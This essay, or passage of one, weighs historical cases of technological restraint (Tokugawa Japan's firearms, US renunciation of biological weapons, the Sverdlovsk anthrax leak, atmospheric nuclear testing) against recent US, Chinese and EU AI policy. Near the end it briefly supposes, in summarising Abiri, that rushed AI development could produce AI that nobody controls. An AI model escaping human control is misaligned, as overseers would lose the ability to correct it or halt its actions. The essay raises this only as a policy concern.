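Japanese historians have since rejected the story itself. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their findings. In 1588 the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants to surrender swords, bows, spears and firearms. But officials cared mostly about who wore a sword in public, because swords marked the warrior class, and they let peasants keep guns for hunting and for driving boar and deer off crops. In 1687 the peasants of the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. After a rebellion in 1637–38, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor returned them in 1639. Dafoe's best example needs correcting, because his interview repeats the older version, in which the shogunate paid gunmakers to stop making guns until the country forgot how.

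The Japanese kept their guns but mostly stopped improving them. The shogunate restricted who could make them, and a country at peace had little use for better ones. Enomoto also describes how people kept gun violence down without giving up their guns. Villages decided who could be trusted with a gun, and one took a man's gun away because the villagers thought he was selfish. Lords and peasants had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other, even during a protest. There is no sign that these safeguards caused Japan to fall behind.

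Japan's weakness became obvious in July 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived near Edo (now Tokyo) with four warships, two of them steamers, to demand that Japan open its ports. He returned early in 1854 with a larger squadron, and the shogunate signed a treaty opening two ports to American ships. Further treaties in 1858 let foreign consuls try their own citizens and took away Japan's control of its tariffs, which it didn't fully regain until 1911.

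This supports Bellafiore's claim up to a point. A government that had fallen far behind could not refuse what a stronger one demanded. But Japan remained self-governing, and even with better muskets in every village, it would still have faced steamships and heavy naval guns. The shogunate's ban on building large ships probably did more damage than the lack of better muskets, and officials lifted it within months of Perry's first visit.

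The shogunate held back to keep the Tokugawa in power and the classes in their places, not to protect ordinary people. So Japan's experience is evidence about the harm a state suffers from holding back for two centuries, but much weaker evidence about the harm from a measure that slows one use of a technology by a few months.

### Why isolation lasted, and why China fared worse

Japan's isolation lasted about two centuries, partly because of the sea. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out that a country on the Asian steppe would have felt the threat of invasion much sooner. Japan was also militarily strong in the early seventeenth century, with many veterans and guns as good as Europe's, and the Europeans who reached it came in small numbers from the other side of the world. No neighbour tried to conquer it in the years that followed. The shogunate let Dutch merchants trade at Nagasaki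 throughout, so it had some news of events elsewhere.

All of this meant that falling behind carried little risk until distant countries industrialised. Steam engines and factories then let them send powerful fleets to East Asia and keep those fleets supplied. A policy that had been safe for generations became dangerous within a few decades, and a government watching only its neighbours would have had little warning.

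The shogunate did have one warning, China's defeat in the First Opium War of 1839–42. Britain went to war after Chinese officials destroyed opium belonging to British merchants, and it forced China's Qing dynasty to open five ports, hand over Hong Kong and pay an indemnity. In a second war, from 1856 to 1860, British and French troops occupied Beijing and burned the emperor's Summer Palace. The Qing had never given up guns, and in the eighteenth century they had used cannon and matchlocks to conquer much of Central Asia. But after that they faced few serious rivals and their weapons changed little, so China fell behind without ever deciding to hold back.

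China's next few decades also make it hard to say that advancing would have saved it. From the 1860s Qing officials built arsenals and shipyards, and bought two German ironclads more heavily armoured than any Japanese warship. Japan still beat China in 1894–95, took Taiwan and collected a huge indemnity. Since about 1850 non-Western countries have generally adopted new weapons much faster than other new technology, according to the Journal of Politics blog's *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*. China fits that pattern, since it had modern ships but lacked the industry, finances and unified command to use them well. It was also recovering from the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that had killed perhaps 20 million people.

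The Qing dynasty is mixed evidence that military and civilian technology succeed or fail together, because the failures that mattered most were political. For example, China's northern fleet fought almost alone in the war with Japan while the southern fleets stayed out.

### What catching up cost the Japanese

Japan recovered quickly. Toru Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, writes that Japanese gunners had begun learning Western methods after the Opium War and that the shogunate planned in 1855 to make 10,000 modern muskets. In 1865 the lord of Satsuma, a domain in the south-west, watched a contest between old and new guns. At 200 yards, the matchlock experts mostly missed a metal target, and the few shots that hit barely marked it. Then an eleven-year-old boy fired an American breech-loading rifle, and every bullet sank halfway into the metal. Satsuma bought about 6,600 guns through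 the port of Nagasaki in 1867–68.

Satsuma and its allies overthrew the shogunate in 1868 and set up a new government in the name of the Meiji emperor. Within 40 years Japan had defeated both China and Russia. The two-century gap had not led to permanent subjection, but Japan could catch up only because foreigners were willing to sell it weapons and teach it how to make them. A state that could not buy the leading technology would have a harder time catching up.

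Catching up did burden Japanese citizens. Rifle warfare required large numbers of drilled infantry under central command, and in 1873 the new government introduced conscription. Its announcement described military service as a "blood tax". Some villagers took the phrase literally, and riots broke out in western Japan. The government paid for its reforms mainly with a new land tax, set at 3 per cent of the assessed value of each plot, which farmers owed in cash however bad the harvest.

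The samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, lost the most. Hoya notes that even the shogunate's earlier rifle reforms had threatened their existence as a class. In 1876 the Meiji government ended their stipends and their right to wear swords. The next year, Saigō Takamori, who had helped found the regime, led a revolt in Satsuma. The conscript army crushed it, and more than 12,000 people died across both sides.

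Japan's drive to modernise and stay independent harmed its citizens, but some of the people it harmed also benefited. Peasants lost sons to the army but gained legal equality with the class that had ruled them for centuries. Some of the harm was also avoidable. When farmers rioted in 1876, the government cut the land tax from 3 to 2.5 per cent, losing a sixth of the revenue from it, and Japan still continued to modernise.

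Japan's later history weakens the argument that racing brings safety. After falling behind and having to accept foreign demands, Japan spent decades pushing military technology as hard as it could. It used its new strength to build an empire, fought the United States for control of the Pacific, lost, and came under foreign rule. The real disarmament of Japanese civilians came after that defeat. Enomoto reports that by the end of March 1946 the authorities, under orders from the American-led occupation, had collected 897,786 swords, 395,891 rifles and 384,212 hunting guns.

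### The weapon one side gave up

Biological weapons come closer to a direct test, because one superpower gave them up while the other cheated. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and destroy its stocks. In 1972 both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile them but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. Cross and Carus estimate in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* that the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, whereas most countries' programmes had fewer than 100.

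The United States' decision to give up biological weapons is evidence against the claim that unilateral restraint leads to domination. For the next two decades it had no offensive programme, while its main rival, the Soviet Union, built factories to produce germ weapons. The Soviet Union won no territory or concessions through these weapons, and it collapsed in 1991.

Cross and Carus think biological weapons have little military use. Their effects are slow and hard to control, and the only large-scale use on record is Japan's against China during the Second World War. A secret weapon is also a poor means of coercion, because a government can't threaten an enemy with something it denies having. Only the United States and Egypt ever admitted to having biological weapons while their programmes were active.

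Nuclear weapons further reduced what the United States stood to lose by giving up biological weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Cross and Carus likewise report that the United States, Britain and France gave up biological weapons in favour of nuclear deterrence. In the safeguard condition, p, the chance that the Americans would fall behind in biological weapons, was close to 1 once they stopped and the Soviets did not. But D, the resulting loss, was small because being behind in that one technology did not leave them defenceless.

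A state without nuclear weapons or another deterrent could not have been so relaxed. The United States may also have been lucky. Its intelligence agencies grossly underestimated the Soviet programme. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, report that a single Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Cheating did not bring the Soviet Union dominance in peacetime, but nobody knows what the weapons would have done in a major war.

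American restraint did little to reassure the Soviets. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, recalled after defecting that he and his colleagues assumed Nixon's announcement was a trick. Biological research fits Jervis's description of a technology whose offensive and defensive forms look alike, and no one could inspect American laboratories. But Cross and Carus doubt that the security dilemma explains most such programmes. They find that ambitious scientists and officials often pushed for a programme first and looked for a military purpose later, so a government may blame a rival for a race that its own scientists and officials want.

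### The leak at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet biological weapons programme killed Soviet citizens. In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, pieced together what happened from visits they made in 1992 and 1993. They used gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and a list that the government had drawn up to compensate relatives. From these they identified 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived. (Wampler and Blanton give at least 68 deaths, the number of names on the government's list. Meselson and colleagues removed three names for lack of medical evidence and added one unidentified man.)

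They then mapped where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Of these, 57 had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from a military laboratory called Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five patients lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes there that began on Monday 2 April. Weather records showed that this was the only day between the start of the classes and the first illnesses when the wind blew along the line. Contaminated meat could not have produced this pattern. According to Wampler and Blanton, people involved in the programme later revealed that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

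Secrecy probably made the accident worse. The military did not tell even local health authorities what they were dealing with, and according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, those authorities might have saved more lives if they had known. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax only on 11 April, nine days after the release. By the end of that day at least 21 people had died, going by the dates that Meselson and colleagues list. Posters warned the public about uninspected meat. The government continued the programme after the leak and moved production to Stepnogorsk, where scientists made a strain three times as lethal.

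Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992, thirteen years after the accident. Until then, even outside experts had trouble establishing it. Meselson himself told the US Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. States in a race have reasons to hide the harm it does to their own people, so the known harm at any time is likely to be less than the actual harm.

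The American programme had exposed citizens too. The Army told the Senate in 1977 that it had carried out 239 open-air tests over two decades, some over cities. In 1950, the Navy sprayed San Francisco with bacteria it believed were harmless. Giving up biological weapons removed the main reason for such tests, and the United States did not fall behind its rivals in any way that mattered. For biological weapons, then, a state could avoid harming its citizens by ending its programme.

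### Fallout from nuclear tests

Nuclear weapons were different because neither superpower believed it could safely stop. Nuclear testing was a version of Buzan's defence dilemma in which the weapons harmed people without a war.

Between 1951 and 1962 the United States exploded about 100 nuclear devices above ground in Nevada. The explosions scattered radioactive iodine-131, which settled on pastures far downwind. Cows grazing there passed the iodine into their milk. When children drank the milk, the iodine collected in their thyroid glands, which received a more concentrated dose than adults' glands because they are smaller.

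In 1997 the National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency, published a study of these exposures that Congress had ordered in the early 1980s. The institute estimated that the 160 million people then living in the country received an average thyroid dose of about 2 rads, with young children receiving several times as much. It estimated that the iodine would cause between 11,300 and 212,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer over those people's lifetimes, with a central figure of 49,000, or about one person in 3,300. The range is wide because nobody measured most of the doses at the time and the risk from a given dose is uncertain. Thyroid cancer is usually curable, so the number of deaths would be much lower. The estimate excludes the effects of all other radioactive substances in the fallout.

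Officials could have prevented much of this harm without cancelling any tests. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so only about 3 per cent is left after 40 days. Officials could have told farmers to feed their cows stored hay for a few weeks after each test, or told dairies to turn fresh milk into cheese or powder. These warnings would have caused some public alarm but would not otherwise have hindered the weapons programme. Instead, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, assured people downwind that they were safe. It did give advance notice to Kodak and other manufacturers of photographic film, because fallout had been spoiling their products.

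The Soviet Union treated its own people at least as badly. It carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan between 1949 and 1989, 116 of them above ground. It did not evacuate the nearby villages before the first one. After a test in August 1956, fallout drifted over the industrial city of Ust-Kamenogorsk, and 638 people went to hospital with radiation poisoning, according to a secret Soviet report revealed in 2017. The government then set up a clinic to study the effects of the fallout and called it a dispensary for brucellosis, a disease people catch from livestock. Kazakhstan's government has said that about 1.5 million people were exposed, though this counts everyone in the affected area, including many who never fell ill.

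### How the tests went underground

Public pressure grew after March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands exploded with more than twice the expected force. Fallout reached islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Later that year, researchers and volunteers in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth and measuring the strontium-90 in them. Strontium-90 is a product of nuclear explosions, and bones and teeth absorb it as if it were calcium. Levels rose with the number of tests, which parents could understand without knowing any physics.

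The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 with no formal agreement or inspections. The Soviets, who had evidently prepared in secret, resumed in September 1961 and soon exploded the largest bomb ever made. Aschenbrenner fears this kind of breakout in AI. But it did not put the Soviets ahead. The Americans resumed underground tests within two weeks and atmospheric tests the following spring. They also kept their large lead in intercontinental missiles, which their intelligence agencies had discovered in 1961.

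Negotiators then tried to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections. An underground explosion can resemble a small earthquake, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviets offered no more than three. Explosions in the air were much easier to detect from outside, because aircraft could collect the debris. The three countries therefore agreed in August 1963 to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

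The Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but barely slowed the arms race. The United States carried out about 700 of its 1,054 nuclear tests after the treaty. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported it on condition that underground testing went ahead vigorously. The physicist Edward Teller opposed it because he thought it would obstruct research on missile defence. The treaty did end some experiments, such as high-altitude explosions, but no visible loss of security followed. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but neither overtook the superpowers.

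Here two rivals protected their own citizens and went on competing, which Bellafiore's all-or-nothing choice doesn't allow for. They could do it because engineers had already found another way to run the tests, each side could detect cheating without entering the other's territory, and voters in at least one of the countries were demanding a change. The solution was partial, since some underground tests leaked and both sides went on to build many more warheads.

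Soviet citizens had no comparable way to pressure their government until its last years. In February 1989, after two underground tests leaked radioactive gas, the Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov started a movement against the nuclear test site. Mass protests followed, the last test took place that October, and Kazakhstan closed the site in 1991.

Americans who fell ill waited until 1990 for Congress to set up a compensation scheme, which was too late for many of them. It paid $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of the Nevada tests and later developed certain cancers, $75,000 to people who had taken part in the tests, and $100,000 to uranium miners. By the time it lapsed in 2024, it had paid about $2.6 billion to some 40,000 people. That was less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the roughly $5.5 trillion that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, estimated in 1998 the United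 States had spent on nuclear weapons. Congress revived the scheme in July 2025, raised the payment for downwinders to $100,000 and included people in New Mexico who had lived near the first nuclear test, in 1945.

### How much a few cases can settle

Different cases support different answers. Sweden worked on a nuclear bomb in the 1950s, gave up the idea in the 1960s, and stayed independent despite being close to the Soviet Union. In the 1990s, Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. These two cases aren't fully comparable, though, because Ukraine never had full control of the weapons on its soil.

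The famous cases of states holding back also tend to be the ones that ended badly. Historians write much more about Perry's ships than about technologies that a country declined without consequence. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, although its supporters warned that the Soviets and Europeans would take the lead. They did, but the Soviet airliner carried passengers for less than a year, and Britain and France never recovered what they spent developing Concorde. A list of such cases would make holding back look safer than the usual examples do.

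Older history offers some support for that view. In *No True Scotland*, criticalmaas collects examples of premodern societies whose technology developed in surprising ways and argues that they are evidence against the idea that only one path is viable. But most of those societies faced slower and more distant competition than states do now, so by Dafoe's conditions they had more freedom to take different paths.

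AI may also differ from all of these technologies in a way that matters to Bellafiore's argument, because a small lead in AI could grow. AI systems already do a growing share of the work of building their successors, whereas a better rifle did not help its owner design the next one and a stock of anthrax did not speed up biology. If a small lead does grow this way, the recoveries of Meiji Japan and the harmless failure of Soviet cheating are poor guides to what a state that falls behind can expect. They remain better guides for uses of AI that don't feed back into research, such as chatbots for children.

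## What governments have done in the name of the AI race

Governments have made many decisions about AI with rivals in mind, and they have put many of their reasons in writing. If Bellafiore is right, we would expect a state that believes it is in a race to drop its citizens' protections and cite the race as the reason. Officials in Washington, Beijing and Brussels have all made some version of the race argument, the claim that a safeguard must be dropped or delayed because it would help a rival state. Their governments have removed some protections and tried to remove others, but they have also kept many and added new ones.

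### The Action Plan and the companies' advice

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he could do without Congress. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests.

Six months later the administration published its strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" and compares the contest to the space race. It recommends that federal agencies repeal rules that hinder AI and limit a state's AI-related funding if its AI laws might make the money less effective. It also asks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to review its past cases and try to undo any order that unduly burdens AI innovation.

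That last recommendation soon led to the loss of a consumer protection. In 2024 the FTC had barred a company called Rytr from selling an AI tool that could write detailed fake product reviews. In December 2025 the commission set the order aside, citing the Action Plan, although a tool for generating fake reviews has no obvious bearing on competition with China. The commission's two Republican members had also voted against the case in 2024, before the Action Plan existed, so the order might well have been set aside even without an AI race.

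The plan does contain some protections. It would have the Department of Labor study how AI affects jobs, and it calls for investment in biosecurity and in methods for controlling AI systems. Under the plan, states may also pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation.

AI companies sent policy advice to the federal government in March 2025, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes from several of their submissions. OpenAI argued that state AI laws could weaken national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also to develop the ability to test any powerful system quickly. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and used the rivalry to argue for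 more data centres and looser copyright limits on training data. The race argument was therefore used to support policies that could harm residents of states with AI laws and authors whose work the companies wanted to use.

### The attempt to stop state laws

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so state legislatures have written most AI-specific rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing such rules for ten years. Supporters warned that without this moratorium the country would lose to China. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate, had said that America should beat China by out-innovating it, without "European-style regulations".

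The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. Members of both parties and several Republican governors had objected, mainly over child safety and states' rights, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer from October 2026. The tally exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once he had clearly lost. Still, the race argument failed in a Congress controlled by the president's party, and the state laws survived.

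Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". It told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of those laws. States with laws on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money. The order also told the president's advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety and on state governments' own use of AI.

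An executive order directs federal agencies but can't cancel a state law, so the administration had to rely on lawsuits and the threat to withhold money, and its results have varied. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has opposed each federal attempt to override state laws since that December.

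Colorado offers the clearest example of a weakened protection. In 2024 the state passed the first broad American law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. It would have required companies to assess and manage the risk that such systems discriminate. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered a request to suspend it, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains. In May the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. Under the new law, companies must tell people when an automated system is used in a decision about them and explain an adverse outcome within 30 days. People can also ask for human review, but companies must provide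 it only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and people can't sue if a company breaks the law.

The Justice Department's case had little to do with China. The department argued that companies could comply with Colorado's law only by taking race, sex and religion into account, which would violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In the statements quoted by Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), officials attacked "woke DEI ideology", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion policies. Colorado's governor had expressed reservations about the law when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it after industry complained. Federal pressure may have hastened its replacement, but local opposition could have produced much the same result. In July 2026 the administration still cited the law in a proposal against state AI rules, although,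 as Sequeira (2026) notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Colorado had already repealed it.

Minnesota has so far kept its 2026 ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images. The law sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violated freedom of speech. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited so long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company has appealed.

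California has gone further and added protections. In 2024 opponents of a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models warned on a website, paid for by Andreessen's investment firm, that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but in his veto message he objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people would use them. A year later he signed a milder law, in force since January 2026, that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York and Illinois have also passed laws aimed at the largest developers.

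In Congress, politicians who want to override state AI laws have started to offer new federal protections in return. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That blocking power would be stronger than anything in Biden's order. Congress had passed neither draft by late October.

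### Ninety days, or thirty

In May 2026 Trump used the race argument against a safeguard his own staff had prepared, an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models. He called off the signing ceremony hours before it was due to start. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026).

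Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony, which may also have been a reason for the postponement. Nobody outside the White House can say how much each reason mattered.

Twelve days later Trump signed an order almost identical to the leaked May draft, as Pompilio (2026) points out in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. The main change was how long the government could have a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. The draft allowed up to 90 days, the signed order allows 30, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order also states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing.

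So the government may have lost 60 days of access because of the race argument, though companies could have refused to give that access anyway. The order exists because officials were worried about what these models could do. Under its text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers based on their ability to attack and defend computer systems. The order is therefore primarily a national security safeguard, and it would do nothing about a model that left children unable to write.

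The Decoder reports in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* that, on the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release and for independent audits. Fifteen months earlier, the company had asked for a voluntary partnership and cited China as a reason to avoid burdensome rules. It may have changed its mind about the danger, or it may have decided that one strict national law was better than many state laws.

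### China's rules and the people they protect

China's leaders also describe AI as a contest. A 2017 government plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and in 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that China must occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. Yet China adopted binding rules for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, before the United States or the European Union did. If rivalry alone determined policy, one would expect China to have left its AI companies unregulated.

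In *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), the political scientist Jinghan Zeng argues that the American chatbot's success made China fear both losing ground in technology and threats to its ideological and regime security, since a chatbot might give answers the party forbids. China responded by regulating generative AI to preserve stability at home while building up its own capabilities. The Chinese company DeepSeek then produced a model good enough to alarm Washington, and the race intensified. This follows the usual pattern of a security dilemma, except that one of China's fears concerned its own population.

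China softened its AI rules for fear of falling behind. A draft from April 2023 would have required output to be true and accurate, a standard no chatbot could meet. The final rules, in force since 15 August 2023, ask providers to take steps to improve accuracy. Abiri describes a blanket licensing requirement that was also dropped from the final version. The rules apply only to services offered to the public, so a laboratory or a company can develop and use AI internally without complying. China thus treated consumer products differently from other uses, an option that Bellafiore's all-or-nothing choice leaves out.

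Later rules cover labelling, children and AI companions. Most of them protect both users and the party.

| Chinese rule | What it does for users | What it does for the party |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI services (August 2023) | Providers must protect personal data and keep minors from becoming dependent | Output must uphold "core socialist values"; services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment |
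| Minors online (January 2024) | Games, video and social media services must limit the time and money that children spend | The rules place child protection under party leadership |
| Labels on AI-generated content (September 2025) | People can see that a picture, voice or text came from a machine | Hidden data in each file identify the provider, which helps officials trace it |
| AI companions (draft, December 2025) | Services would remind users to take a break after two hours, and a person would take over if a user threatened suicide | Companions could not produce content that endangers national security or spreads rumours |

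Where the party's interests conflict with those of citizens, the party's come first. When regulators loosened the 2023 draft, they dropped the strict accuracy requirement, which might have helped readers, but kept the controls on political content. A service also needs a security assessment because it could influence public opinion, not because it could harm its user. Chinese citizens can't vote out the officials who write these rules, or campaign freely against them.

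But some of the protection is real, and a Chinese parent may have more legal help in limiting a child's use of a chatbot than an American parent has. Bellafiore describes an adversary that lacks "the same concern for its people". That description fits China poorly, since its government limits how long children may play online games. The government may be acting out of concern for its future workers and soldiers rather than for the children themselves, but the children would still benefit.

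China's rules also weaken a common form of the race argument. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, praised the president for revoking a Biden order that had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". China's rules were already in force when Biden signed the order at the end of October 2023. They mostly covered content, while Biden's order was mostly about the safety of powerful models. Even so, American legislators could require labels on AI images or limit children's dependence on chatbots without imposing anything on American companies that their Chinese competitors don't face at home.

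### Europe's postponement

The European Union passed the world's first comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, in 2024. It bans a few uses, including social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse for it. The Act classes some other systems as "high-risk", such as those that sort job applicants, grade students or assess people for loans. Companies must manage the risks of these systems, keep records and make sure a person can oversee them. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026.

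In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI by up to 16 months, to December 2027. High-risk AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices would have until August 2028 to comply. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI, which were already in force, would stay.

The Commission gave two reasons. One was competitiveness. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in innovation, partly because of its technology rules. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The other reason was practical. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, for reasons unrelated to competition with the United States or China. Without them, a company might spend heavily and still break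 the law.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a directive it had proposed in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation in court. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement. In the same week the American vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The proposal had already been stuck for more than two years, however, so the withdrawal may not have been a response to American pressure.

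In Europe, the race argument is mostly about prosperity, and the country furthest ahead is an ally. The feared outcomes are slower growth and dependence on American companies, which are serious but much milder than the subjection in Bellafiore's argument. This makes D smaller in the safeguard condition, so a European government should accept a larger risk of falling behind in return for protecting people. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School at the University of Cambridge, argues that the arms-race metaphor harms countries other than the two leaders because it makes AI policy look like a choice of sides, when those countries need to find out where their own supply chains are vulnerable.

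### Abiri's case against the sacrifice

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the policy of giving up safeguards for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". He grants for the sake of argument that the race is real, and asks whether deregulation would make a country safer. It would do so only if the lead gained by deregulating lasted, the safeguards slowed development enough to matter, and winning the race added more security than rushing took away.

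Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead comes mostly from comparisons of American and Chinese models. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 over 2024. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and drew $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who change employers and countries.

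The test scores exaggerate the convergence. By the end of 2024 the best models were answering about 90% of MMLU questions correctly, which left little room for a gap. The figures also date from before AI did much of the work of improving AI, so they are a weak guide if leads now start to grow. But they are evidence that a delay of a few months need not be fatal, because China was recently further behind than that and recovered.

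Abiri also cites Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, who argue that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. If Chinese companies advance partly by learning from American models, an American safeguard that slowed American companies would also slow Chinese ones somewhat. That would make p, the added chance of falling behind, smaller than the length of the delay suggests, though a leader that stopped altogether could still be overtaken.

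On the third requirement, Abiri argues that deregulation makes a country less secure. In the near term it removes defences against cyberattacks and machine-made propaganda. Later it could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually it could lead to AI that nobody controls. These are good reasons for safeguards against those dangers, even for officials who care only about national security. They are weaker reasons for protecting people from unemployment or the loss of skills, since a country could suffer both and still be well defended. For those harms, Abiri's case depends on his first two points, that leads don't last and that well-designed rules slow development only a little.

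### Who promoted the race, and whether it exists

Transformer's 2026 investigation blames technology companies for much of the race story's influence. It draws on a forthcoming paper by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and two colleagues. According to the investigation, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official concluded that Altman was using the claim as a sales pitch. The next year, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned them that restricting facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors. By 2026 a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen's firm had raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable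 China to gain global AI superiority".

The investigation also gives reasons to doubt that China is in the race that Americans describe. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for using AI across the economy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, which a national project to build AGI would probably require. A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that the first line of the American Action Plan made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

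Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funded research groups that helped shape Biden's restrictions on selling chips to China. Its main funding therefore comes from one side of the argument over how to handle the rivalry.

The best reply is that the rivalry is real, regardless of who profits from saying so. The evidence for it includes Xi's speeches, not just claims by American lobbyists. Several Chinese AI companies have said that they want to build AGI, and a government can seek military advantage from AI without any interest in superintelligence. Even according to the investigation, some people who warn about China have legitimate concerns. Bellafiore's argument also doesn't depend on China racing towards AGI, because a China that put good AI into every factory and warship could still gain a large advantage over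 a country that did not.

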